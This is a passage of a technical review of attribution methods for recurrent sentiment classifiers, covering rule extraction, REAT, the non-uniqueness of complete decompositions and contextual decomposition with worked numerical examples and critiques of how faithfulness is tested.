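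Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, trained a similar LSTM on the same Treebank task and extracted rules from gradient-based scores for short word sequences, which could skip up to two words. The rules had a macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 80.2% against the LSTM's own predictions, and an accuracy of 71% against the correct labels. Sushil and colleagues could not compare their rules directly with those of Murdoch and Szlam, whose code is not public.

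A rule list can also do well without any knowledge of the network, because a phrase like "pretentious mess" is a sign of a bad review whatever the network does with it. Murdoch and Szlam quote an earlier result of 82.6% on the Treebank for Naive Bayes, a simple method that counts words in the training data. This beats all three sets of LSTM rules, even though it explains nothing about the LSTM.

Even close agreement with the network's predictions would not prove that the word scores are right. Sushil and colleagues built an artificial task in which a known rule labeled medical documents as sepsis or not, based on mentions of infection and inflammation. For one LSTM, they found two rules that matched its predictions with a macro F1 score of 99.97%. When they ranked the words in each document by the scores behind those rules, only 50.2% of the top words were among those that had determined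 the label. Part of this shortfall comes from their list of relevant words, which they describe as noisy. For instance, it includes all of "no signs of", although "no" may be enough.

Low rule accuracy is just as hard to interpret, because a faithful score can produce poor rules. Murdoch and Szlam list sentences that the LSTM classified correctly and the rules did not. The rules classified one sentence as positive because it contained "witty dialogue", although the reviewer was complaining about how the film treated that dialogue. They classified another as negative because of the word "mess", although the reviewer was praising a "gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess". The LSTM took the surrounding words into account, which a list of fixed phrases cannot do. Sushil and colleagues similarly object that each of the 2017 rules tests for a single phrase and so misses how phrases combine.

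The averaging hides this kind of variation too. A phrase that strongly helps the positive class in half its occurrences and strongly hurts it in the other half may get a middling score, even if its score in each sentence is correct. The experiment therefore tests whether the scores are useful on average across a collection of documents. It provides little evidence about whether the score of one word in one sentence is right, which is what someone asking about a particular prediction wants to know.

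### REAT

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, proposed a method called REAT that works on several kinds of recurrent network. It decomposes the hidden state instead of the cell state. REAT starts from the update rule

$$h_t = \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1} + \tilde h_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the share of the old hidden state that the network keeps and $\tilde h_t$ is whatever the current step adds. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a sum with the same form as the sum of retained writes. Let $P_t$ be the product of all the factors after step $t$. The score of the word at step $t$ for class $c$ is

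$$S_t = W_c\big[P_t \odot (h_t - \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1})\big].$$

The rule holds exactly for the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM that has no separate cell state. A GRU updates its hidden state by

$$h_t = u_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1-u_t) \odot g_t,$$

where the update gate $u_t$ plays the part of the forget gate. Setting $\alpha_t = u_t$ makes each term of the sum a retained write. Because the output layer reads the hidden state directly, there is no final tanh and the order of addition makes no difference. Poerner and colleagues had adapted the 2017 decomposition to GRUs a year earlier, and their formula is algebraically the same as REAT's.

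For an LSTM the rule is only an approximation. Du and colleagues ignore the tanh and treat the cell state as $h_t / o_t$, which leads to

$$\alpha_t = \frac{f_t \odot o_t}{o_{t-1}}.$$

This is an odd measure of how much the network keeps. They define $\alpha_t$ as lying between 0 and 1, but if the output gate rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while the forget gate is 0.95, the formula gives 8.55. The score itself remains reasonable, because almost all the output gates cancel when the factors are multiplied together. Writing $R_t$ for the retention factor of step $t$, the score simplifies to

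$$S_t = W_c\big(o_T \odot [\,R_t \odot \tanh(c_t) - R_{t-1} \odot \tanh(c_{t-1})\,]\big).$$

Murdoch and Szlam's score is the same expression with $\tanh(R_t \odot c_t)$ in place of $R_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$, so for an LSTM the two methods differ only in whether they apply forgetting before or after the tanh. In the three-step example, REAT's scores are 0.293, −0.013 and 0.269, fairly close to the decomposition's.

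The gap can be much larger when the cell's value is large. Suppose the value is 3 and the cell later keeps 30% of it. Applying the forget gate first gives tanh(0.9), or 0.716, while applying tanh first gives 0.3 × tanh(3), or 0.299. The LSTM forgets first and applies tanh at the end, so the 2017 score follows the network more closely here.

### Many exact decompositions

REAT's scores always add up to the logit, even for an LSTM, where the update rule is only approximate. They would do so for any values of $\alpha_t$, so the correct sum is not evidence that the approximation is accurate.

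To prove it, recall that $P_t$ is the product of all factors after step $t$. It follows that $P_T = 1$ and $P_{t-1} = \alpha_t \odot P_t$. The term for step $t$ is then

$$(h_t - \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1}) \odot P_t = P_t \odot h_t - P_{t-1} \odot h_{t-1}.$$

When we add these terms from step 1 to step $T$, each $P_t \odot h_t$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends:

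$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(P_t \odot h_t - P_{t-1} \odot h_{t-1}\big) = P_T \odot h_T - P_0 \odot h_0 = h_T,$$

since $P_T = 1$ and $h_0 = 0$. The proof uses nothing about the network except its hidden states, and the factors need not even lie between 0 and 1.

The next table shows the running example under several choices of factors, with all output gates set to 1. The hidden values after the three steps are 0.617, 0.561 and 0.549.

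| Factors at steps 2 and 3 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.5 (the forget gates, as in REAT) | 0.293 | −0.013 | 0.269 | 0.549 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.617 | −0.056 | −0.012 | 0.549 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.549 | 0.549 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.154 | 0.126 | 0.269 | 0.549 |
| 2 and 3 | 3.701 | −2.019 | −1.133 | 0.549 |

With factors of 0, the last word gets the entire score. With factors of 0.5, the word whose write to the cell was negative gets a positive score. All five splits are complete, so completeness alone cannot show that a decomposition is right. That depends on the reason for choosing its factors.

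Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, made this point about the 2017 decomposition, which they described as "exact, but not unique". They noted that Murdoch and Szlam justified it by the performance of the rules. Their own approach was to build a network for which there is a better reason to prefer one split. It reads text one character at a time, and each character $x_t$ selects a matrix $M_{x_t}$ and a list of numbers $b_{x_t}$:

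$$h_t = M_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}.$$

The network has no gates and no tanh. Each step adds $b_{x_t}$, which depends only on the current character, and later matrices carry it forward. A GRU's addition at step $t$, $(1-u_t) \odot g_t$, depends on the earlier words too, as an LSTM's write does, and even the exact fit to the GRU does not remove this dependence. The network's matrices also account for content that moves from one unit to another, which the LSTM's cell-by-cell sum cannot do.

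In one example, the network had read "annual reve" and was predicting the next letter. Its top prediction was "n", as in "revenue", but removing the contributions from "annual" changed it to "r", as in "reverse". Some indirect influence remains, because the matrices of later characters can still change how much an earlier character contributes.

The network performed about as well as an LSTM of similar size on a collection of Wikipedia text, needing 1.58 bits to encode each character against the LSTM's 1.59 (fewer is better). It did worse on the larger Billion Word Benchmark, needing 1.36 bits against 1.1 for an LSTM with about as many parameters.

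### Tests of REAT

Du and colleagues tested whether REAT identifies the parts of a text that the network relies on. In 142 Treebank texts made of two parts joined by "but", they deleted the part with the higher score and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger drop means the method scored the more important part higher. They compared REAT with gradient methods and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text. They also tested a naive version of REAT that ignores forgetting by setting all factors to 1.

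| Method | GRU | LSTM | Bidirectional GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 0.272 | 0.243 | 0.068 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
| Gradient times input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| LIME | 0.209 | 0.188 | 0.092 |
| REAT without forgetting | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |

The bidirectional GRU reads the text in both directions. REAT did best on all three networks, and leaving out the forgetting reduced its result by about a third or more. Both versions of REAT are complete, so this drop is evidence that the choice of factors matters.

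The test is fairly easy, however, because each text has only two parts and a method only has to choose between them. In a sentence with "but", the second part often gives the overall verdict. REAT's factors favour recent words, which may help it here even when its scores are otherwise poor. The comparison does not include a rule that always deletes the second part, so we cannot tell how much of REAT's advantage comes from this preference. It also leaves out Murdoch and Szlam's score, the closest alternative. On the GRU, where REAT fits exactly, its lead over gradient times input was only 0.010.

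Another test used texts that contain both a positive and a negative word, according to human-compiled lists. A method passed on a text if it gave the positive word the higher score for the positive class. For the LSTM, REAT passed on 89.7% of 78 Treebank texts and 83.8% of 99 Yelp texts. Without forgetting, it passed on 87.2% and 83.8%, a difference of two texts. Even a perfect method should fail on a text if the network has learned the wrong sentiment for one of the words.

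Du and colleagues found such a misunderstanding. Their LSTM was 99.97% confident that a sentence calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" was negative, and REAT assigned "terribly" the largest contribution to that prediction. When they replaced the word with "extremely" or "very", the prediction changed to positive, with 81.29% and 99.53% confidence respectively. They then changed "extremely" to "terribly" in two positive reviews, and both predictions became negative. These are only a few examples, but they test the explanation by changing the word it identifies, and there is no particular reason to expect a complete but arbitrary split to pass that test.

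REAT also gives scores to phrases. Du and colleagues motivate this with "not dislike", where "dislike" alone is negative but the combination is not. For a phrase from step $q$ to step $r$, the score is

$$S_{q \dots r} = W_c\big[P_r \odot h_r - P_{q-1} \odot h_{q-1}\big].$$

By the same cancellation as in the proof, this is exactly the sum of the scores of the words in the phrase. Du and colleagues attribute the other methods' weaker results partly to their summing word scores to score a longer passage, but REAT does the same. As in the earlier "not good" example, the score of "dislike" already includes any effect that "not" and the words before the phrase have on "dislike". The score of "not dislike" therefore mixes the joint effect of the two words with the effect of the earlier words on them, and no choice of $\alpha_t$ can separate these effects inside the step's own addition.

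## Contextual decomposition, step by step

The additive cell decomposition and REAT both treat what the network adds to the cell at each step as a single block, so in "not good" they cannot separate what "good" contributes from how "not" changes it. Contextual decomposition (CD) splits this block into parts. The block is the product of an input gate and a candidate value, each a function of a sum of terms from the current word, the previous hidden state and a fixed bias. Murdoch and colleagues trace these terms through the network and sort the results by whether they come from a chosen phrase.

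Suppose the phrase runs from word $q$ to word $r$. At every step, CD splits both the cell state and the hidden state in two:

$$
c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c, \qquad h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t.
$$

The phrase part, $\beta$, contains the contributions of the phrase alone. The remainder, $\gamma$, contains everything that involves other words, including their joint effects with the phrase. All four lists start at zero, and the network stays unchanged. After the last word, the logit of class $j$ is $W_j\beta_T + W_j\gamma_T$, where $W_j\beta_T$ is the phrase's CD score for that class. With two classes, Murdoch and colleagues report the difference between the two scores.

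CD splits the states at every step rather than once at the end, because the phrase can keep affecting the memory through the hidden state long after the network has read it. Each split is computed from the split at the step before.

### Dividing an activation among its inputs

The input gate at step $t$ is the sigmoid of four terms:

$$
i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i\beta_{t-1} + V_i\gamma_{t-1} + b_i).
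$$

Splitting $V_i h_{t-1}$ into two terms is exact because matrix multiplication distributes over addition. The sigmoid and tanh are nonlinear, so CD needs a rule, called activation splitting and written $L$, for dividing their output among the terms of their input.

The 2017 method faced the same problem with the final tanh and added the terms in reading order, which favours whichever comes first. The four terms above have no natural order, so Murdoch and colleagues average over all possible orders. For two terms, the share of the first is

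$$
L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac12\Big(\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \big[\tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]\Big).
$$

The first bracket is what $y_1$ adds if it comes first, and the second is what it adds if it comes after $y_2$. For $N$ terms, the rule becomes

$$
L_{\tanh}(y_k) = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\big[\tanh(s_{k,\pi} + y_k) - \tanh(s_{k,\pi})\big],
$$

where $\pi$ runs over all $N!$ orders and $s_{k,\pi}$ is the sum of the terms that precede $y_k$ in that order.

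The formula is an instance of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. A member's Shapley value is the amount the earnings rise when that member joins the group, averaged over all possible orders in which the members could join one at a time. In this case the members are the terms, and the earnings are the tanh of the sum of the terms present. The shares always add up to the total, equal terms get equal shares, and a term of zero gets nothing. For two retained writes of 1.0, the 2017 score assigns 0.762 to one and 0.202 to the other, while this formula assigns half of the total to each.

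The "not good" example shows what this achieves. The candidate value at "good" was $\tanh(0.8 - 1.5) = -0.604$, where 0.8 came from the word itself and −1.5 from the hidden state that "not" left behind. The two shares are

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\tanh}(0.8) &= \tfrac12\big[0.664 + (-0.604 + 0.905)\big] = 0.482\\
L_{\tanh}(-1.5) &= \tfrac12\big[-0.905 + (-0.604 - 0.664)\big] = -1.087
\end{aligned}
$$

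"Good" now gets a positive share of a negative candidate value. The share of "not" is below −1, which is outside the range of tanh. This is possible because "not", when it comes second, lowers the candidate from 0.664 to −0.604, a drop of 1.268.

Separately, the two inputs would give 0.664 and −0.905, which add up to −0.241. The actual value is 0.363 lower, a difference due to the joint effect of the two inputs. Averaging assigns half of this difference to each input, so the share assigned to "good" already depends on its context.

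Murdoch's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, restates the method but misprints the last term of the two-term formula as $\tanh(y_1)$ instead of $\tanh(y_2)$. With this misprint, the formula gives each term half of the total, whatever their sizes. "Good" and "not" would both get −0.302, and the shares would still add up exactly to the total.

Murdoch and colleagues describe their splitting as an approximation to Shapley values. Averaging over all orderings of the terms in a single activation gives the exact Shapley values for that activation. The resulting attributions for the whole network are not Shapley values, because CD splits each activation separately and then combines the pieces. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) treats CD as an approximation that cannot give a word's exact effect on the prediction, because words interact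 nonlinearly.

Exact Shapley values for whole words would take far more computation. According to the documentation of diagnnose, a software library that calculates Shapley values, the work grows exponentially with the number of features. A 40-word review has about 1.1 trillion subsets of words, whereas four terms have 16.

### The bias and the missing half

Since tanh(0) is 0, the shares of a tanh add up to its full value. But σ(0) is ½, and the averaging divides only the change from the starting point, so the shares of a sigmoid gate would add up to ½ less than the gate. They have to add up to the whole gate because CD multiplies them out next. The 2018 paper gives the formula for tanh and describes the sigmoid version only as analogous, which leaves open how to assign the remaining ½.

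The code answers this. INK Lab @ USC's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), a collection of programs from a research group at the University of Southern California, includes an adapted copy of the CD code that carries Murdoch's copyright notice. There the bias simply gets σ(b), so the half goes to the bias. If $p$ is the total input from the phrase, $r$ the total from everything else and $b$ the bias, the shares of a gate are

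$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{bias:}\quad & \sigma(b)\\
\text{phrase:}\quad & \tfrac12\big[\sigma(p+b) - \sigma(b)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\sigma(p+r+b) - \sigma(r+b)\big]\\
\text{rest:}\quad & \sigma(p+r+b) - \sigma(b) - \text{the phrase's share}
\end{aligned}
$$

Giving the half to the bias makes sense because if CD divided it among the words, a word with no effect on a gate would still get credit for part of it.

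These formulas also put the bias first in every ordering. Murdoch and colleagues write that this restriction improved their results, but they give no figures. The restriction also makes sense because the bias is the same for every text, and σ(b) is the gate's value when there is no input. Each other input's contribution is then measured as a change from that value.

If a gate has a bias of 1 and receives an input of 1.2 from a word, putting the bias first assigns 0.731 to the bias and 0.169 to the word. Averaging over both orders, while still assigning the sigmoid's value at zero (0.5) to the bias, would give 0.681 and 0.219. If the word's input rose to 4, the bias's averaged share would drop to 0.621, although the bias had not changed.

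The paper splits each gate among four terms: the current word, the phrase's part of the hidden state, the rest of the hidden state, and the bias. The code instead first adds the current word to the phrase or the rest, whichever it belongs to, and then splits the gate among three terms. The difference is usually small, but it matters when inputs within the phrase or within the rest cancel. Suppose the current word is in the phrase and contributes 3 to a gate, the phrase's earlier words contribute −3, the other words contribute 1, and the bias is 0. The code attributes 0 to the phrase, while the four-way split attributes 0.060 to it.

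### Multiplying out the gates

Once every gate and candidate value is a sum of shares, the products in the cell equation become sums of cross-terms, each of which pairs a share of a gate with a share of whatever the gate scales. Let $a$ stand for $f$, $i$ or $g$, and let the superscripts $p$, $r$ and $b$ mark the shares of the phrase, the rest and the bias, so that $a_t = a_t^p + a_t^r + a_t^b$. The bias share is always $a_t^b = L(b_a)$. The other two depend on whether the current word belongs to the phrase:

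$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{inside } (q \le t \le r):\quad & a_t^p = L(W_a x_t) + L(V_a\beta_{t-1}), \quad a_t^r = L(V_a\gamma_{t-1})\\
\text{outside } (t < q \text{ or } t > r):\quad & a_t^p = L(V_a\beta_{t-1}), \quad a_t^r = L(W_a x_t) + L(V_a\gamma_{t-1})
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $L$ is the sigmoid version for the two gates and the tanh version for the candidate value. The write, $i_t \odot g_t$, then has nine kinds of cross-term, which CD sorts as follows:

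| | Candidate: phrase | Candidate: bias | Candidate: rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input gate: phrase** | phrase part | phrase part | remainder |
| **Input gate: bias** | phrase part | remainder | remainder |
| **Input gate: rest** | remainder | remainder | remainder |

A cross-term belongs to the phrase if the phrase supplies at least one factor and other words supply neither. The old memory follows the same rule. The phrase's old content stays in the phrase part to the extent that the phrase or the bias keeps the forget gate open, and everything else goes to the remainder. The full recursion is

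$$
\begin{aligned}
\beta_t^c &= (f_t^p + f_t^b)\odot\beta_{t-1}^c + i_t^p\odot(g_t^p + g_t^b) + i_t^b\odot g_t^p\\
\gamma_t^c &= f_t\odot\gamma_{t-1}^c + f_t^r\odot\beta_{t-1}^c + i_t^r\odot g_t + (i_t^p + i_t^b)\odot g_t^r + i_t^b\odot g_t^b\\
\beta_t &= o_t\odot L_{\tanh}(\beta_t^c), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t\odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma_t^c)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two lines add up to $c_t$, and the two halves of the third line add up to $h_t$, so the split is complete at every step. Before the phrase begins, $\beta$ is zero and $\gamma$ equals the ordinary state.

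In the appendix that gives the general recursion, Murdoch and colleagues misprint the conditions for words outside the phrase. In the forget-gate equation for the remainder, the condition is "t > q, t < r", which describes steps within the phrase. In the equation for the write, it is "t < q, t > r", which no step can satisfy if the comma means "and". Both should read $t < q$ or $t > r$, as in the sentence above the equations. A program that followed the printed conditions would produce parts that don't add up to the cell state. Murdoch's thesis repeats the misprints and drops one of the cross-terms.

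We can apply the recursion to the earlier example, "not good", with "good" as the phrase. We assume the input gate's value of 0.900 comes from a bias of 1 and an input of 1.2 from "good", so the bias's share is 0.731 and the word's is 0.169. The candidate has no bias, and its shares are 0.482 for "good" and −1.087 for "not". The sentiment cell was empty beforehand, so the forget gate has nothing to scale.

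| Input gate share | Candidate share | Cross-term | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good", 0.169 | "good", 0.482 | 0.082 | phrase part |
| bias, 0.731 | "good", 0.482 | 0.353 | phrase part |
| "good", 0.169 | "not", −1.087 | −0.184 | remainder |
| bias, 0.731 | "not", −1.087 | −0.794 | remainder |

The phrase part is 0.434 and the remainder is −0.978. They add up to −0.544, the same write as before. The additive cell decomposition assigned all of it to the step of "good", while CD splits it into a positive contribution from "good" and a larger negative one that involves "not". The phrase part still depends on context, since "good" would get 0.598 in "very good".

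Two choices in this sorting are less natural than the rest. One is that CD does not split the output gate. A later word that closes the output gate therefore shrinks the phrase's score directly, whereas one that closes the forget gate adds an opposing amount to the remainder. If the words after a phrase lowered the last output gate from 0.90 to 0.05, the phrase's score in that cell would become 18 times smaller, even though the phrase did not cause the change. Murdoch and colleagues note that they could have split the output gate like the forget gate, but that doing so did not improve their results.

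The other concerns the product of the two biases, $i_t^b \odot g_t^b$, which no word influences. The paper always puts it in the remainder. Even a phrase that covers the whole text doesn't get the whole logit, because these products accumulate in the remainder. INK Lab @ USC's copy of the code assigns the product to the phrase at steps inside the phrase and to the remainder elsewhere. The score of the whole text then equals the logit, apart from any bias in the output layer.

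The drawback is that a phrase's length alone can increase its contribution. Suppose the input gate has a bias of 1 and the candidate a bias of 0.1, so that each step adds 0.073 to the phrase part. If the forget gate stays at 0.90, a five-word phrase accumulates about 0.30 in that cell, whatever the words are. A comparison of long and short phrases may therefore depend on which version of CD produced the scores.

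### After the phrase ends

The forget gate raises a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use CD to measure memory. After the phrase, the current word is outside it, and the old phrase part carries over as

$$
\big[L_\sigma(V_f\beta_{t-1}) + L_\sigma(b_f)\big]\odot\beta_{t-1}^c.
$$

The LSTM multiplies the cell's content by the whole forget gate, but CD multiplies the phrase part only by the shares of the gate that come from the phrase and the bias. If a word after the phrase helps keep the gate open, CD moves the content that survives because of that word to the remainder.

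Suppose the forget gate has a bias of 1 and receives 1.2 from other words and nothing from the phrase. The gate's value is σ(2.2), or about 0.90, but CD multiplies the phrase part by only σ(1), or about 0.73. After ten such steps, the cell still holds 35% of the phrase's original content, but the phrase part holds only about 4%. CD assigns the other 31% to interactions between the phrase and later words.

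These percentages are calculated from the equations, not measured on a trained network. The calculation also assumes that the phrase does not write to the cell again through the hidden state, although the terms $i_t^p \odot (g_t^p + g_t^b)$ and $i_t^b \odot g_t^p$ would allow it to.

When the phrase contributes nothing to the forget gate, the phrase part shrinks to σ(b) times its previous value at each step, no matter which words follow. The following table holds the gate at 0.90 and varies how much of that value comes from the bias.

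| Forget gate bias | Input from other words | Share credited per step | Cell keeps after 10 steps | CD credits after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0.500 | 35% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.731 | 35% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.881 | 35% | 28% |
| 3 | −0.8 | 0.953 | 35% | 62% |

All four cells retain the content equally well, but the amounts CD credits differ by a factor of several hundred. In the last row, CD credits more than the cell still holds because other words lower the gate below its resting level.

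The same thing happens when a word erases the memory. In "dull start but superb ending", the retained write of "dull" was −0.087, mostly because the forget gate fell to 0.20 at "but". If "dull" is the phrase, and the cell's forget gate has a bias of 1 and otherwise depends only on the current word, CD multiplies the original write of −0.600 by 0.731 four times to get −0.171, almost twice the amount actually retained. The difference, +0.084, goes into the remainder.

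This is consistent with Murdoch and colleagues' definition of the phrase part, which is supposed to contain only what comes from the phrase. If other words held the gate open or closed it, the outcome isn't due to the phrase alone. But $\beta_T^c$ therefore doesn't measure how much of the phrase's content the cell still holds. A small phrase part can mean either that the cell forgot the phrase or that later words kept it in the cell. The retained writes are a better measure of how much remains.

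### Interaction scores

CD can score a phrase of any length directly, so it can also measure how much a combination of words adds beyond its parts. Murdoch and colleagues score the whole phrase and subtract the scores of the parts:

$$
\text{interaction}(A, B) = \text{score}(AB) - \text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B).
$$

They use this to study negation, where $A$ is the negating word and $B$ is the words it negates. For "not good", suppose the sentiment cell's output gate and output weight are both 1 and the negation cell doesn't directly affect the logit.

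| Phrase | Phrase part of the sentiment cell | CD score |
|---|---|---|
| not | −0.794 | −0.70 |
| good | 0.434 | 0.33 |
| not good | −0.544 | −0.50 |
| Interaction | −0.184 | −0.13 |

The interaction in the cell is exactly one cross-term from the earlier table, 0.169 × −1.087. This term is the extra negative content that enters the cell because "good" opened the input gate while "not" lowered the candidate. Contextual decomposition assigns it to the phrase part when the phrase contains both words, and to the remainder when the phrase is either word alone. The interaction in the final score differs slightly because the last tanh adds another joint effect.

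The interaction is small compared with the scores of the two words. The table doesn't list the joint effect inside the candidate's tanh (−0.363) separately, because activation splitting has already given half of it to each word. CD's interaction scores therefore mainly measure the products of shares from different gates, and leave out much of the interaction inside a single activation. In this example, most of the reversal appears in the strongly negative score for "not" rather than in the interaction. A different rule for dividing the candidate value would change the scores of "not" and "good" and their interaction, but not the score of "not good", because that phrase gets the whole write under any rule.

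In "dull start but superb ending", the word "but" writes nothing to the cell, so its own phrase part is zero, just as its retained write was. Its effect on the forget gate multiplies content that belongs to "dull", and CD puts that product in the remainder. If the phrase is "dull start but", however, CD attributes the low forget gate entirely to the phrase. With the same bias of 1, the final phrase part is −0.211 for "dull start" and −0.058 for "dull start but". The interaction is therefore +0.153, which is the effect of "but" erasing earlier content, and CD attributes it to the combination of "dull start" and "but". The additive cell decomposition has no such interaction term.

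Murdoch's thesis also uses "interaction" for a simpler quantity, the change in score when a word joins a phrase. The thesis presents agglomerative contextual decomposition, which builds phrases by joining neighbouring words and ranks the candidates by this change. Adding "not" to "good" changes the score by −0.50 − 0.33, or −0.83. This figure includes the −0.70 that "not" gets by itself, so it is much larger in magnitude than the −0.13 above, and the two kinds of interaction score aren't comparable.

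Single-word CD scores also don't add up to the logit in general. Within one run of CD, the phrase's part and the remainder add up to the total, but each word's score comes from a different run. In "not good", the two words' scores add up to −0.37, while the total is −0.50. The difference is the interaction between the words. Longer phrases also have interactions among three or more words.

### Computing cost

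One run of CD scores one phrase. According to Murdoch, a run takes about as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network. Scoring every word in a text of $T$ words therefore takes $T$ runs of $T$ steps each, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. The additive cell decomposition produces all its word scores in a single pass.

For a 40-word review, scoring every word takes 1,600 steps instead of 40. Scoring each of the 820 runs of consecutive words takes 32,800. If the review is twice as long, scoring every word takes four times as many steps, and scoring every run takes about eight times as many. Murdoch and colleagues say they limited their analysis of Yelp reviews to those of at most 40 words, a quarter of the average length, because of computing time.

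Since the phrase part is zero until the phrase begins, a program can avoid some of this work by storing the states from one ordinary pass and starting each run at the first word of the phrase. This roughly halves the number of steps needed to score every word, to 820 for the 40-word review, but the number still grows with the square of the length. INK Lab's copy starts every run at the first word of the text. It accepts several separate stretches of text as one phrase, so one run can score "not" and "good" together even when other words stand between them.

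## Sentiment tests and the problem of context

Contextual decomposition is meant to separate a phrase's own contribution from the effect of the rest of the sentence on it. Murdoch and colleagues tested this on LSTMs that classify film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and business reviews from Yelp as positive or negative. No one knows the true contribution of a word inside such a network, so they compared the method's scores with the word weights of a simpler model and with labels that people had given to phrases.

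### Single words

The simpler model was a logistic regression, which gives every word a fixed coefficient and adds the coefficients up. On the Treebank it reached 83.2% accuracy, against 87.2% for the LSTM. On Yelp, a version that also counts short word sequences reached 94.3%, against 95.4% for the LSTM. Murdoch and colleagues argue that people generally trust the coefficients of an accurate regression as a measure of word importance, so good word scores from the LSTM should resemble them. They measured this with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the paired values lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

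| Method | Treebank | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |
| Occlusion | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Additive cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 |

CD did best on the Treebank, just ahead of integrated gradients, but on Yelp the 2017 method outperformed it. To tune integrated gradients, Murdoch and colleagues consulted the method's creators, used a row of full stops as the baseline and divided each review's scores by their standard deviation. They also left out about 6% of the Yelp reviews because numerical problems made their scores unusable.

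### Phrases that go against their surroundings

In the earlier example "used to be my favorite", the word "favorite" has a regression coefficient in the 93rd percentile. In a Yelp review containing the phrase, the other four methods scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

Murdoch and colleagues then searched the Yelp data for similar cases. They used the regression to find phrases of up to five words that were strongly positive or negative (an absolute score above 1.5) but contained a shorter phrase of strongly opposite sentiment. The other four methods gave the positive and negative subphrases nearly identical score distributions. CD clearly separated the two, though the paper shows this only in plots.

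A test on longer phrases is quantitative. It uses Treebank reviews in which a phrase covering between one third and two thirds of the text has the opposite label from the whole review. One such review praises an actress and then, after "but", complains about her choices. A one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures how well each method separates the positive phrases from the negative ones. It is the share of positive phrases that score above a threshold minus the share of negative phrases that do, taken at the threshold where this difference is largest. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means that the share of positive phrases above the threshold never exceeds the share of negative ones.

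CD reached 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. The additive cell decomposition got 0 and tended to score the negative phrases higher than the positive ones. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases.

The additive cell decomposition's poor result partly reflects the test's design. Every phrase came from a review of the opposite sentiment, so a method that gave each phrase the sentiment of the whole review would get 0. The additive cell decomposition tends to do this because each write to the cell depends on everything the network has read so far, which is why it assigned −0.544 to "good" in the earlier "not good" example. Forgetting could add to the effect. If the network erased most of the praise when it read "but", a small score for the praise correctly describes what the memory still holds. The test favors methods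 that recover a phrase's own sentiment, which is what Murdoch and colleagues designed CD to do.

### Negation

The last of the main tests used CD's interaction scores. The Treebank divides each phrase into two parts. Murdoch and colleagues searched the training data for phrases of fewer than ten words whose first part had one of eleven negation words, such as "not" or "lacks", near its start and whose second part was positive or negative. The interaction should be positive for a phrase like "isn't a bad film" and negative for one like "isn't very interesting".

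The CD scores for the two kinds of negation are clearly separated. Both sets also lie towards the outer edges of the range of interaction scores for short phrases, so negation is an unusually strong interaction by CD's measure. Occlusion was the only other method compared that could produce interaction scores. The rest score a phrase by adding up the scores of its words, which makes every interaction zero. Occlusion's scores for the two kinds of negation overlapped around zero.

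The phrase part of the final hidden state is a list of numbers, so it can also serve as a summary of the phrase's meaning. Murdoch and colleagues averaged these lists over all occurrences of each word and two-part interaction, and looked for the nearest neighbours. The closest matches to "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", while the closest matches to "bad" included "dull" and "awful". They describe this evidence as anecdotal.

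### Do these tests measure faithfulness?

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, call comparison with the coefficients of a bag-of-words regression "not adequate" because the regression ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use. They add that the phrase tests might also mislead, because the regression scores and human labels for a phrase ignore the rest of the sentence. Their own tests use arithmetic problems with known answers and word deletion.

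The objection is strongest against the word correlations. A program that printed the regression's coefficients without looking at the LSTM would get a perfect 1. If an LSTM had learned to treat "favorite" as a bad sign after "used to be", any method that correctly scored the word as negative there would get a lower correlation. The table therefore shows how closely each method's scores match the usual sentiment of words, and a higher correlation does not necessarily mean a more faithful method.

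The phrase tests have another problem, which comes from the rule CD uses to split an activation. Because tanh is an increasing function, a positive input raises its output whatever the other inputs are, so both halves of the splitting formula are positive. If "favorite" pushes a candidate value up, CD gives it a positive share of that value even when the candidate ends up negative. Part of CD's success with such words follows from this rule. That success is evidence that the network's first response to the word is positive, but much weaker evidence about how the network uses that response.

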